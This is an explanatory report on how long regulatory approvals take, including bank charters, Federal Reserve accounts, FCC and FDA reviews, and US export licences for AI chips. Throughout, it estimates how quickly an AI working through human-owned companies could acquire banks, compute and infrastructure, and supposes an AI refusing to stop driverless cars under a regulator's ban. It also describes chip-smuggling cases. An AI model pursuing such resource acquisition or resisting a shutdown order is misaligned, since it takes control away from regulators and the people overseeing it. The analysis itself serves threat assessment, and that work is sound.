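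A registry can check only a company's forms because a bad company mostly harms people who chose to deal with it. A failed bank can cost the government's insurance fund billions of dollars, and an unsafe medicine can kill patients who had no way to test it, so regulators try to predict how an applicant will behave. The applicant may not follow its business plan, so they also look at the managers' past conduct and at how much the owners would lose if the plan failed. The law requires the FDIC, the federal agency that insures deposits, to weigh seven factors when a new bank applies, including its capital, its likely earnings and the character of its managers.

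An AI could write the plan and perhaps find the investors. It has no banking career for regulators to check, so they would judge the people it worked through.

### Opening a US bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks. The OCC's *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021) sets out the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The organisers, at least five humans, meet OCC staff before they apply.
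2. They file a business plan and name a chief executive. Organisers, directors, senior officers and large shareholders also hand over fingerprints, personal histories and financial details.
3. They publish a notice in a local newspaper, and the public generally has 30 days to comment.
4. OCC examiners check backgrounds and interview the people involved. They may also talk to community groups and rival banks.
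5. The OCC gives or refuses preliminary approval. It aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application.
6. The FDIC decides whether to insure the deposits. The two agencies encourage organisers to apply to both at once.
7. The organisers raise the capital within 12 months of preliminary approval, hire staff, test their systems and pass an inspection. The bank must open within 18 months of that approval.

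A fast AI would make most of its time savings in the second step. The human organisers would still have to understand what it wrote, because the OCC may treat a need for many clarifications as a sign that they don't know how a bank works. They also can't pay an adviser a fee that depends on the OCC's decision.

A healthy existing banking group can set up another full-service bank more quickly, because it can receive the OCC's preliminary approval automatically after 45 days.

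### Erebor, the fast case

Palmer Luckey and Joe Lonsdale, two technology billionaires, founded Erebor Bank to serve technology companies and wealthy individuals. The bank applied to the OCC on 11 June 2025 and received a decision four months later, a pace Banking Dive described as quicker than before.

| Stage | Official time | Erebor's time |
|---|---|---|
| OCC's preliminary approval | 120 days from a complete application | 126 days from filing |
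| FDIC's approval | 120 days for a first decision, under rules announced in August 2026 | 62 more days |
| Final preparation and opening | Within 18 months of preliminary approval | Under 8 more weeks |

Banking Dive reported that Erebor opened in early February 2026 with $635 million in capital. The OCC and FDIC require Erebor's main form of capital to equal at least 12% of its assets for the first three years. If all $635 million counted, the bank could hold about $5.3 billion in assets, including about $4.7 billion funded by depositors and lenders. An investment company with the same capital couldn't take deposits.

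The approval letter, the OCC's *Application to Charter Erebor Bank, National Association, Columbus, Ohio (Proposed)* (2025), names 11 people whom the OCC accepted as organisers, directors or officers. For its first three years, the bank needs the OCC's agreement before appointing a new director or senior officer or significantly changing its business plan. An AI that wanted to use a bank for a purpose outside the plan would therefore have to disclose that purpose or break the charter's conditions.

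Erebor also had to request its final inspection at least 60 days before opening. Unless the OCC relaxed this condition, Erebor must have made the request in early December, before the FDIC had decided, so some of the waits overlapped. If the OCC and FDIC review an application at the same time, each taking 120 days, and the bank then gives its 60 days' notice, it can open after 180 days. Six months is therefore an optimistic estimate for a well-prepared new group, and it excludes the time spent recruiting. Skadden's *Bank Charter Update* (2026) advises applicants to prioritise recruiting good managers and directors. An AI could contact candidates quickly, but experienced bankers would still take time to leave their jobs.

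Erebor was an unusual applicant, with famous backers and an application made when regulators wanted more new banks. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the approval a fast track for friends of the president. According to American Banker's *OCC conditionally approves Erebor's de novo charter*, bank directors must normally live within 100 miles of the main branch. The OCC waived this rule for six of Erebor's seven directors.

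### How other applicants fared

Brian Graham of the advisory firm Klaros Group told Banking Dive that in earlier years, agencies under presidents of both parties generally missed the four-month deadline. The Treasury Department reports that the OCC completed 99% of licensing applications and notices on time in fiscal 2023. That is consistent with Graham's account because the figure covers every type of filing, and very few of them can have been for new banks. Banking Dive reported that the OCC received 18 charter applications in 2025, about as many as in the previous four years combined.

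More recent applicants have waited less. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) counted 40 applications over 18 months and said it had decided many of them within 120 days of receiving the complete application. National Mortgage News' *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026) found that the OCC had met its 120-day goal for most requests over about six months. Most applicants in 2025 wanted national trust charters, which let a firm hold assets for customers but not take deposits or lend, so their waits may not predict how long a full bank would wait.

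Faster decisions have also come with more rejections. The OCC's June bulletin, *Filing Decision Process* (2026), warned that staff would return seriously incomplete applications without meaningfully processing them. Lucy (2026) reported in *Zerohash charter application returned in first for OCC* that the OCC returned one from the digital-asset company Zerohash on 17 July. The company planned to file again the next month. The OCC also refused a trust bank to the payments company Wise, according to Simpson Thacher's *OCC Signals Heightened Focus on De Novo Charter Application Quality* (2026). It turned down the Dutch online bank Bunq because of problems with its finances, business plan and management, according to Law360's *OCC Denies EU Fintech's Charter Bid Over 'Significant' Gaps*. The lender Upstart, however, won conditional approval on 23 July.

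Because the 120 days run from a complete application, weeks lost on a returned one may never count.

The FDIC has tried to speed up its part. Under the FDIC's *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), an applicant that meets the requirements gets a provisional decision within 120 days and final approval during the following 12 months. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still considers a full national charter the fastest route to a new insured bank.

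### Custodia, the slow case

Even a chartered bank needs a master account at a regional Federal Reserve Bank to get direct access to the payment systems that banks use to send each other money. Custodia, a digital-asset bank chartered by Wyoming, applied to the Kansas City Fed for a master account in October 2020. According to the application form, processing might take five to seven business days.

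Custodia waited 27 months for a decision and sued over the delay before it got one (Crowdfund Insider, *Wyoming's Custodia Bank Is Seeking Full Tenth Circuit Review*). The Kansas City Fed refused its application in January 2023, citing risks to financial stability. Custodia then argued that the law entitled an eligible bank to a Federal Reserve master account, but a district court disagreed in March 2024. The Tenth Circuit upheld that ruling in October 2025 (*Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors*, 2025), and its judges voted 7–3 against a rehearing in March 2026. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 16 November 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit*, 2026).

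Custodia spent just over six years seeking a Federal Reserve master account and does not have one. Anyone estimating the delay for a discretionary licence therefore needs to estimate the probability of refusal as well as the number of months.

Applying for more limited access may help. The Block's *Custodia's five-year fight for a Fed master account effectively ends* (2026) reported that the Kansas City Fed gave the crypto company Kraken a limited master account, the first of its kind, days before the March vote. The Federal Reserve was also working on a wider scheme for "skinny" accounts. A bank without any master account can pay another bank to handle its transfers.

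### Three ways to avoid the wait for a charter

A company can buy a bank that already has a charter. In February 2020 the online lender LendingClub agreed to buy Radius Bancorp, the owner of an online bank, for $185 million. It completed the purchase on 1 February 2021, a little under a year later. That was no faster than Erebor's wait for a new charter, but LendingClub got a bank that already had customers and staff.

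Anyone buying a controlling stake in a bank must normally give regulators 60 days' notice, which regulators can extend, and a corporate buyer may need further approvals. The 130-day average for mid-sized US bank deals in 2026 is based mostly on buyers that regulators already knew as banks. The British lender OakNorth announced its purchase of Community Unity Bank in Michigan in March 2025. The OCC approved its application about 20 months later, on 19 November 2026, and EconoTimes could not confirm that the deal had closed (*OakNorth Wins U.S. Approval To Acquire Michigan Bank, Secure National Charter*, 2026).

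A company that only wants to move other people's money needs a money-transmitter licence in almost every state. In Texas, according to the legal database Counsel Stack, an application is approved automatically if the commissioner does not decide within 120 days. New Hampshire has the same rule. The 120 days start only when the application is complete, including the FBI's reply to a criminal background check. Texas can extend the period for good cause, while New Hampshire needs the applicant's written agreement to do so.

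An AI could prepare applications for all the states in a day, and the company could start work in each state once that state granted a licence. Covering the whole country would still commonly take more than a year, because the company would have to wait for the slowest state.

The third way is to work through a licensed partner. Many financial-technology companies offer accounts or loans that legally belong to a "sponsor bank". An agreement may take weeks or months, because the bank has to check the company and remains responsible to its own regulators. Customers can lose access to their money if the arrangement fails, as more than 100,000 people did in 2024 when Synapse, a company that connected financial apps to such banks, collapsed.

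An AI that only wants to pay suppliers and receive payments does not need a banking licence, because an ordinary business account or a licensed payment processor is enough.

### Frequencies, foreign calls and satellites

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other, so the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses much of the radio spectrum. It auctions many of the most valuable licences. Bidders spent about $81 billion in an auction for one large block of mobile frequencies that began in December 2020. The FCC granted the licences in July 2021. After a dispute about interference with aircraft instruments, Verizon and AT&T started using them in January 2022, 13 months after bidding began.

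Most users don't need their own frequencies. Anyone can run approved Wi-Fi equipment without an individual licence, and a company can buy mobile service from an existing operator the same day. A company can also lease frequencies from a licence holder who agrees to it, and the FCC can process some simple leases by the next business day.

A company that wants to sell phone service between the United States and other countries needs an international section 214 authorisation from the FCC. The FCC normally grants a straightforward application 14 days after giving public notice of it. If the company has significant foreign ownership, the FCC usually refers the application to Team Telecom, a group of security agencies chaired by the Attorney General. Team Telecom has 120 days for a first review and up to 90 more for a second. The 120 days start only once the group considers the applicant's answers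 complete.

A presidential order set those deadlines in 2020, and before then such reviews had no deadline. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied in September 2011, and the FCC refused the application in May 2019. An American company with only American owners would normally skip the security review, so the human owner's nationality could affect the wait more than the applicant's speed.

Two satellite operators each waited more than a year for approval. SpaceX applied for Starlink in November 2016 and got approval in March 2018. Amazon waited almost 13 months, from July 2019 to July 2020, for approval of its rival network, then called Kuiper. Both companies had to settle questions about interference and space debris.

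The FCC has since tried to shorten the process. Its satellite backlog had halved by December 2025, according to SatNews (2025). On 22 July 2026 it adopted new rules, Part 100, which create what the FCC (2026) calls a "licensing assembly line". Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 2)* explains that standard requirements and targeted checks replace a process that relied on case-by-case review.

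BTW Media describes three changes that could save time:

- A typical application gets a public-notice period of 15 days. The FCC doesn't promise a licence by the end of it.
- Some ground stations may start operating before a final decision, provided that they cause no interference and accept any they receive.
- An operator may get conditional approval before its debris plan is final. The plan must arrive at least six months before technicians join the satellite to the rocket, and the FCC must approve it before they do.

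There is little evidence yet on how long cases take from start to finish under Part 100, so 13 to 16 months is a cautious estimate for a large network and probably too long for a simple ground station. Even with an immediate licence, the operator would have to wait for satellites and rockets. An AI that needed a connection could buy a terminal from an existing operator and have it installed within days.

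### Testing and approving a medicine

Before a company gives an experimental drug to people in the United States, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives these, or sooner if the FDA clears it, unless the agency orders a halt, known as a clinical hold. An ethics committee must also approve the plan, and doctors have to recruit volunteers who give informed consent.

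A company that wants to start quickly may begin in Australia, where many early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notification to the regulator. This can avoid the 30-day wait, but the committee may take several weeks.

The trials take much longer than either wait. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients and must follow each for 12 months. If ten hospitals each recruit ten patients a month, recruitment takes ten months and the whole trial takes 22. With 100 hospitals, recruitment takes one month and the trial takes 13. Adding more hospitals can save at most one more month, because the trial must still follow the last patient for 12 months. An AI could save years by designing a better drug or making fewer failed attempts, but it couldn't shorten the follow-up unless regulators accepted an earlier sign, such as a blood test result, as a substitute.

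Human testing of a new medicine often takes six to ten years. The FDA's standard review then takes 10 to 12 months. If trials take eight years and the review takes 12 months, cutting the review to two months shortens the total by about 9%, from 108 months to 98.

Testing can go much faster, as it did for Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech began their first human trial in April 2020 and asked the FDA for emergency authorisation on 20 November, which it granted 21 days later. They enrolled about 44,000 people in their main trial while the virus was spreading widely, so they soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Governments had also paid for production before the results arrived. An AI company without an emergency or the same public support could not count on finishing in eight months.

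### The FDA's priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced the *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, which offers quick reviews for medicines that serve one of five national priorities, such as responding to a health crisis. When it named the first nine recipients, the FDA promised decisions one to two months after filing.

Some reviews have been that fast. On 1 April 2026 the FDA approved Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron, 50 days after filing by the agency's count and almost ten months before the ordinary deadline. Lilly had licensed the compound in 2018, so the quick review came after more than seven years of development. A voucher doesn't guarantee approval. In February 2026 the FDA rejected Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful, even though the company held a voucher for it.

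The 50 days also leave out work done before the application is complete. In *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, the FDA asks companies to send manufacturing data and proposed labels at least 60 days before the last part of the application. A company that follows this schedule and gets a decision in one to two months has dealt with the FDA for about three to four months. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* in March that people were questioning the then commissioner's claims about the programme's speed.

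Senior officials choose who gets a voucher. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, counted 22 drugs with vouchers, ten of them from companies that had agreed drug prices with the White House. In April 2026 the president ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and the agency announced three within six days. Political priorities clearly affected which drugs got vouchers, though these facts don't prove that officials favoured anyone. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* reports concerns about the programme's transparency and legal basis.

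Drug Discovery News reports that research has also linked drug reviews shorter than 180 days to more safety problems after approval. The link may partly reflect which drugs get fast reviews, since regulators often accept smaller trials for serious diseases.

An AI can't buy one of the new vouchers, because companies aren't allowed to transfer them, but a voucher stays valid if the company that holds it changes owners. Companies can sell the FDA's older priority vouchers, often for around $100 million. That is a high price for cutting the review target by about four months, a small part of the total wait.

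### Losing a licence

Regulators can often withdraw permission much faster than they gave it. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, got a California permit to test cars with safety drivers in September 2014. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles let it test without drivers in October 2018, and Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

On 11 November 2026, just under a year later, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones and one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The order covered Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for testing without drivers, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways,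 Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* explains that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too, where the DMV has no authority. The order took effect smoothly because Waymo obeyed it. If a company's AI had controlled the cars in practice and refused to stop them, the police would have had to deal with the cars directly.

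Other regulators can act just as quickly. California officials closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. The FDA can order a clinical hold by telephone. But regulators can also be slow to withdraw a licence when they see no immediate danger. US agencies asked the FCC to revoke China Telecom's American licences in April 2020. The FCC did so 18 months later and gave the company another 60 days to stop its services.

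| Activity | Official deadline | Observed time | Lawful fast path | What the fast path still requires of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a national bank | 120 days for the OCC's first decision | About 8 months to opening (Erebor) | Work through a sponsor bank | The bank's managers accept and supervise the company |
| Get a Federal Reserve account | None; the form suggested 5–7 business days | 27 months to a refusal (Custodia) | Pay another bank to handle transfers | That bank accepts the customer |
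| Buy a bank | 60 days' notice, which regulators can extend | About a year (LendingClub) | Buy through an existing bank | The bank's directors and regulators agree |
| Transmit money | 120 days from a complete application in Texas and New Hampshire | Often over a year for the whole country | Use a licensed payment firm | The firm checks the company and its owners |
| Sell international phone service | 14 days after notice, or 210 for a full security review | Almost 8 years before the 2020 deadlines (China Mobile) | Work through an authorised carrier | The carrier agrees to provide the service |
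| Run a satellite network | Typically 15 days' public notice, with no promised decision date | 13–16 months under the old rules | Buy service from an existing operator | Someone installs the terminal |
| Start a human drug trial | 30 days | Usually about 30 days, plus preparation and ethics review | Begin in Australia | An ethics committee approves, and patients volunteer |
| Get a medicine approved | 10–12 months after the trials | 50 days from filing (orforglipron) | Priority voucher | Officials grant the voucher and review the trial results |

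## Export licences for advanced chips and dual-use equipment

A company with every licence it needs at home may still need permission to send equipment abroad. This mostly affects dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A chip that trains a chatbot can also help design weapons. Some laboratory machines are dual-use too, and in January 2025 the US government tightened controls on certain flow cytometers, which measure cells, and some mass spectrometers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

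An AI acting through an American-owned company could buy chips in the United States and use them there without an export licence. The wait for a licence matters if the AI wants its hardware in another country or if its company's owners are based abroad.

### From the application to a decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues licences for dual-use exports. Most American exports don't need one. The requirement depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. For example, an exporter can usually send an advanced AI chip to a German company in Germany without a licence, but needs one if that company has a Chinese parent (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). The "D5" in the title refers to BIS country group D:5, which contains more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes,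 including China, Russia and Iran.

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from a Washington think tank, sets out the official timetable, which works roughly like this:

1. The exporter applies online.
2. BIS has nine calendar days for a first review. It can then refer the application to other departments, normally State, Defense and Energy.
3. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation.
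4. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and, if necessary, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy.
5. Within 90 calendar days of receiving the application, BIS must decide it or refer it to the president.

The government estimates that the basic form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, but a difficult application needs much more preparation. A fast AI could save time on that preparation and on its replies to BIS, which can pause the 90-day clock while it waits for a reply. The AI couldn't speed up the departments' review, which can take 39 days before any dispute begins.

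If BIS misses the 90-day limit, the exporter doesn't get a licence automatically and still can't ship. Suing is also difficult, because the 2018 export-control law exempts BIS from the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency's delay.

### Why the published figures range from 38 days to over 300

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023 and 62 days in 2025, according to the bureau's annual reports, cited in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). These are the best figures for a typical application because they cover everything BIS processed, about 38,000 applications in 2023 and 30,500 in 2025. But they combine AI chips with firearms and fracking equipment, so they may be far too low for a difficult chip export.

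Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days for export licences in the first half of 2025, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg article carried by Transport Topics in April 2026. The average covers chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, so it probably understates the wait for exports to China. However, someone familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips for allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, these were unusual sales to allies, and the average is a poor guide to ordinary ones.

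The CSIS survey found much longer review times. Between January and March 2026 it collected 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor and technology companies. Of those who answered the question on review times, 56% reported an average above 180 days and 33% reported an average above 300 days. Only 22% reported an average within the legal limit. These percentages are consistent with 27 answers, so the 33% is probably nine companies.

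Trade associations distributed the survey, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to fill it in. CSIS acknowledges this and says it could not check the answers. The survey is good evidence that some large, experienced exporters waited most of a year, but not of how common such waits are among all applicants.

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran its own survey in July 2026 and also got 31 responses. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 66% of companies had had licences pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years. These are percentages of companies, not applications, so a company with one application stuck for a year and 50 approved in a month would still count towards the 31%.

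The bureau's average and the surveys could all be accurate. If 95% of applications took 45 days and 5% took 385 days, the average would be only 62 days. An average of completed cases also leaves out applications that are still pending.

Two months is a reasonable starting estimate for an ordinary export that needs a licence. For advanced chips going to China, six months to a year would be safer, and there is a substantial chance that the application would still be undecided by then.

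### Fewer staff, more political control and harder cases

BIS lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, after 2024. At least 15 licensing officers left, according to the Bloomberg article, and so did the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Early in 2025, managers told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause lasted for months.

Someone familiar with the bureau gave Bloomberg other explanations for the fall in processed licences, including a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications. The shutdown began on 1 October 2025, just after the fiscal year ended, so it can't have affected the 62-day average in the report for fiscal 2025. It may have lengthened the waits that companies described to CSIS a few months later.

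Applications fell, but the number of processed licences fell further, by about 25%, two people told Bloomberg. If BIS had been receiving and finishing 100 applications a day, it would now receive 85 and finish 75, adding ten to the backlog every day.

Senior officials have also taken more control of individual cases. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. The bureau handles 30,500 applications a year, or about 120 each working day, so one person spending five minutes on each would need ten hours a day. Kessler has software to speed up these checks and need not look at every case. The person familiar with the bureau denied that political control had caused a backlog.

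Companies that complained about delays said Kessler told them to call him to get a licence approved. Some companies in the CSIS survey hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials only to find out the status of their applications. A well-connected company may therefore wait much less than a new one with an identical application. An AI could write the application in minutes but would still need someone with connections to officials.

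Some licence applications take longer because they are hard to decide. In a CSIS survey, companies that named China as a main export market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others. Only seven companies did not name China, and the survey didn't separate each company's China applications from the rest. Several respondents thought BIS was holding applications for exports to China at the last stage until its leaders settled their policy, a delay that more licensing officers would not shorten.

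CSIS considers most of the problems administrative and fixable under existing law. The average delay was 38 days as recently as 2023, so forecasts for several years ahead should allow for it to fall again.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The requirement immediately stopped sales of the chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits.

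Lifting it took much longer. In mid-July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. BIS began issuing them in August, after Nvidia reportedly agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the licences by late August, and described its sales in the following quarter as insignificant.

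On 8 December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. BIS published the necessary rule on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such exports to China, and now it would consider each application on its merits. The rule covers the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance that were already on sale in the United States. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must show or certify that:

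- Exports to China won't delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them.
- The total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau is at most half of what American customers have received.
- The chips aren't for military use or for a buyer on a US blacklist.
- The buyer has physical security and screens anyone who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia.
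- An independent American laboratory has tested a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

An AI could compile the sales data and certifications quickly, but it couldn't speed up the laboratory's work or raise the limit on shipments, which depends on past sales. If American customers had received 100,000 H200s, no more than 50,000 could go to China, however good the application was.

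BIS expected the rule to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, so application volume was unlikely to cause any long wait. On 14 July 2026, 218 days after Trump's approval, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then BIS had licensed a wider group of buyers (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

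The Chinese government also had to approve the imports, and it decided on each one separately. In August it approved the first deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Few locations were acceptable to both governments, because the American rule still presumed refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Hong Kong was a possible exception, since US export rules treat it as part of China.

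Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter ending in October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). But H200s were piling up in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was holding back approvals, so the sales figure probably overstates how many chips the buyers could use. On 17 November Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

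Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relayed a report that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 licences, sometimes over other departments' objections. If the report is right, the official whom companies blamed for slow licences sped these up, and the buyers still waited for Beijing's approval. An estimate of the delay to a cross-border purchase should therefore include the time for the importing country's approval as well as the exporting country's licence.

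### Export licences in other countries

American exporters told CSIS that most US allies finish their reviews within 60 days, though this is a second-hand account of their foreign competitors' experience. Britain's longstanding target is to decide 70% of standard applications within 20 working days.

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers and electronics companies need these magnets for motors. Chinese rules give the commerce ministry 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on an application, which is close to the American average. The requirement still caused shortages within weeks, and in May Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets.

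Politics affects these licences too. In Zheng's survey, 27% of companies said the Chinese government had retaliated against their industry for American licensing delays, including through rare-earth approvals. In late 2025 China began issuing general licences, which let an exporter supply a particular customer for up to a year without applying for each shipment. A company that depended on the magnets could avoid most of the wait if its supplier had one.

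### Exporting without waiting for a licence

A US exporter may be able to ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets the published conditions for a licence exception. The exporter usually decides for itself whether it qualifies, so an AI that knew the rules well could save months. But a mistake can be expensive. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million after misjudging whether its exports from South Korea needed American licences. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions.

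BIS can also review a buyer and approve it in advance as a "validated end user". Suppliers can then send it specified items without applying for a licence for each shipment (Holland & Knight, 2024). BIS can withdraw the status, and it removed three facilities in China from the programme at the end of 2025.

Renting computing power is usually faster than either, because the chips don't have to move. An American company that rents chips in an American data centre waits only for the cloud company. For years, Chinese companies could also lawfully rent advanced chips outside China. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

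Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or with a parent there. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

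Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

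A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under its official timetable, BIS can take 90 days to decide, so even an application filed on the first day could miss the deadline. At the speeds reported to CSIS, most would miss it. The rule is open to comments until 19 January, and BIS could still change it.

Here is how the rules would affect companies that want to use 1,000 H200s for civilian purposes, assuming none of them is blacklisted.

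| Company and plan | Export licence | Wait caused by export rules |
|---|---|---|
| American company buys or rents them in the United States | No | None |
| German company buys them for a site in Germany | Usually no | Usually none |
| American company buys them for its own site in Malaysia | No, if the exporter files reports | Little |
| Malaysian company buys them for a site in Malaysia | Yes | Perhaps two months to a year |
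| Chinese company buys them for a site in China | Yes, plus China's approval | Over eight months for the first approved deliveries in 2026 |
| Chinese company rents them in Malaysia | Yes, for the data centre or its supplier | No record yet |

The company's nationality matters more here than how fast it works. An AI with a cooperative American owner could lawfully avoid the wait for a licence, although data centres and exporters must now check more carefully who owns their customers. Those checks could delay the opening of a large account even for customers who don't need a licence.

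### How much smuggling has supplied, and how quickly

Some buyers have obtained chips without licences. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which they had exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. That averages over $20 million a month, and some of the shipments or attempted shipments took place while lawful exporters were waiting for BIS to restart licensing.

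A much larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed and Nvidia reportedly made deals worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have reached China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Investigators haven't established how many did, so the $12 billion is not an estimate of the value of smuggled chips.

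The investigation has been slow. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, which affected Megaspeed far sooner than any court did. In mid-November 2026, about two years into the investigation, the government was still referring to crimes that "may have occurred".

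Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators found, so they can't show how often smuggling succeeds. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

These cases suggest that a buyer willing to break the law can sometimes get large numbers of chips within months. The schemes also depended on people to buy, store and transport the hardware, any of whom could be caught or talk to investigators. In the Houston case, the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

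## How long a new organisation takes to be trusted

A company with licences and chips still needs suppliers, lenders and customers to deal with it, and they have little evidence by which to judge a new company. Young organisations fail more often than old ones, partly because others do not yet trust them, a problem sociologists call the "liability of newness". Nobody publishes figures for how long trust takes to build, so an estimate has to rely on indirect evidence, such as failure rates at different ages and the length of the records that lenders ask for.

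### Why new organisations are fragile

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the idea in a 1965 essay. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, divide his reasons into internal and external ones. Inside a new organisation, people have to learn unfamiliar roles and work out how those roles fit together. Many of them are strangers, and without routines they have to discuss things that an older firm does by habit. Outside, the organisation has to win customers from competitors those customers already know.

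An AI could solve most of a new organisation's internal problems quickly. A thousand copies of one system could start work with the same methods and would not need months to learn to work together. But customers would be just as attached to their existing suppliers.

How much the AI would gain depends on why young organisations fail. Carroll (1984), in *Organizational Ecology*, reports that Dun & Bradstreet, a business-information company, attributed 48.5% of 7,919 US business failures in 1977 to inappropriate managerial experience and another 44.6% to incompetence. If that were right, a competent AI could avoid more than nine tenths of failures. Carroll contrasts this with the view of organisational ecologists, who study whole populations of organisations and argue that many failures have external causes beyond managers' control. The Dun & Bradstreet categories are also very broad, and almost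 any bankruptcy can look like bad management in hindsight.

Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, compared the internal and external explanations using voluntary social service organisations in Toronto. They counted a listing in the city's community directory and a charity registration number among the signs of outside approval. They found more support for the external explanation. Charities depend heavily on the approval of donors and governments, so the result may be weaker for a firm that sells computing time. Still, it is some evidence that even excellent internal coordination would not solve the larger problem of gaining outside approval.

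### Do failure rates really fall with age?

In 1983 John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested Stinchcombe's idea on US labour unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. They estimated how the death rate changed with age, separately for organisations that dissolved and those that disappeared in a merger. Younger organisations had higher death rates in all three groups. Small organisations also die more often, but the effect of age remained when the researchers allowed for size.

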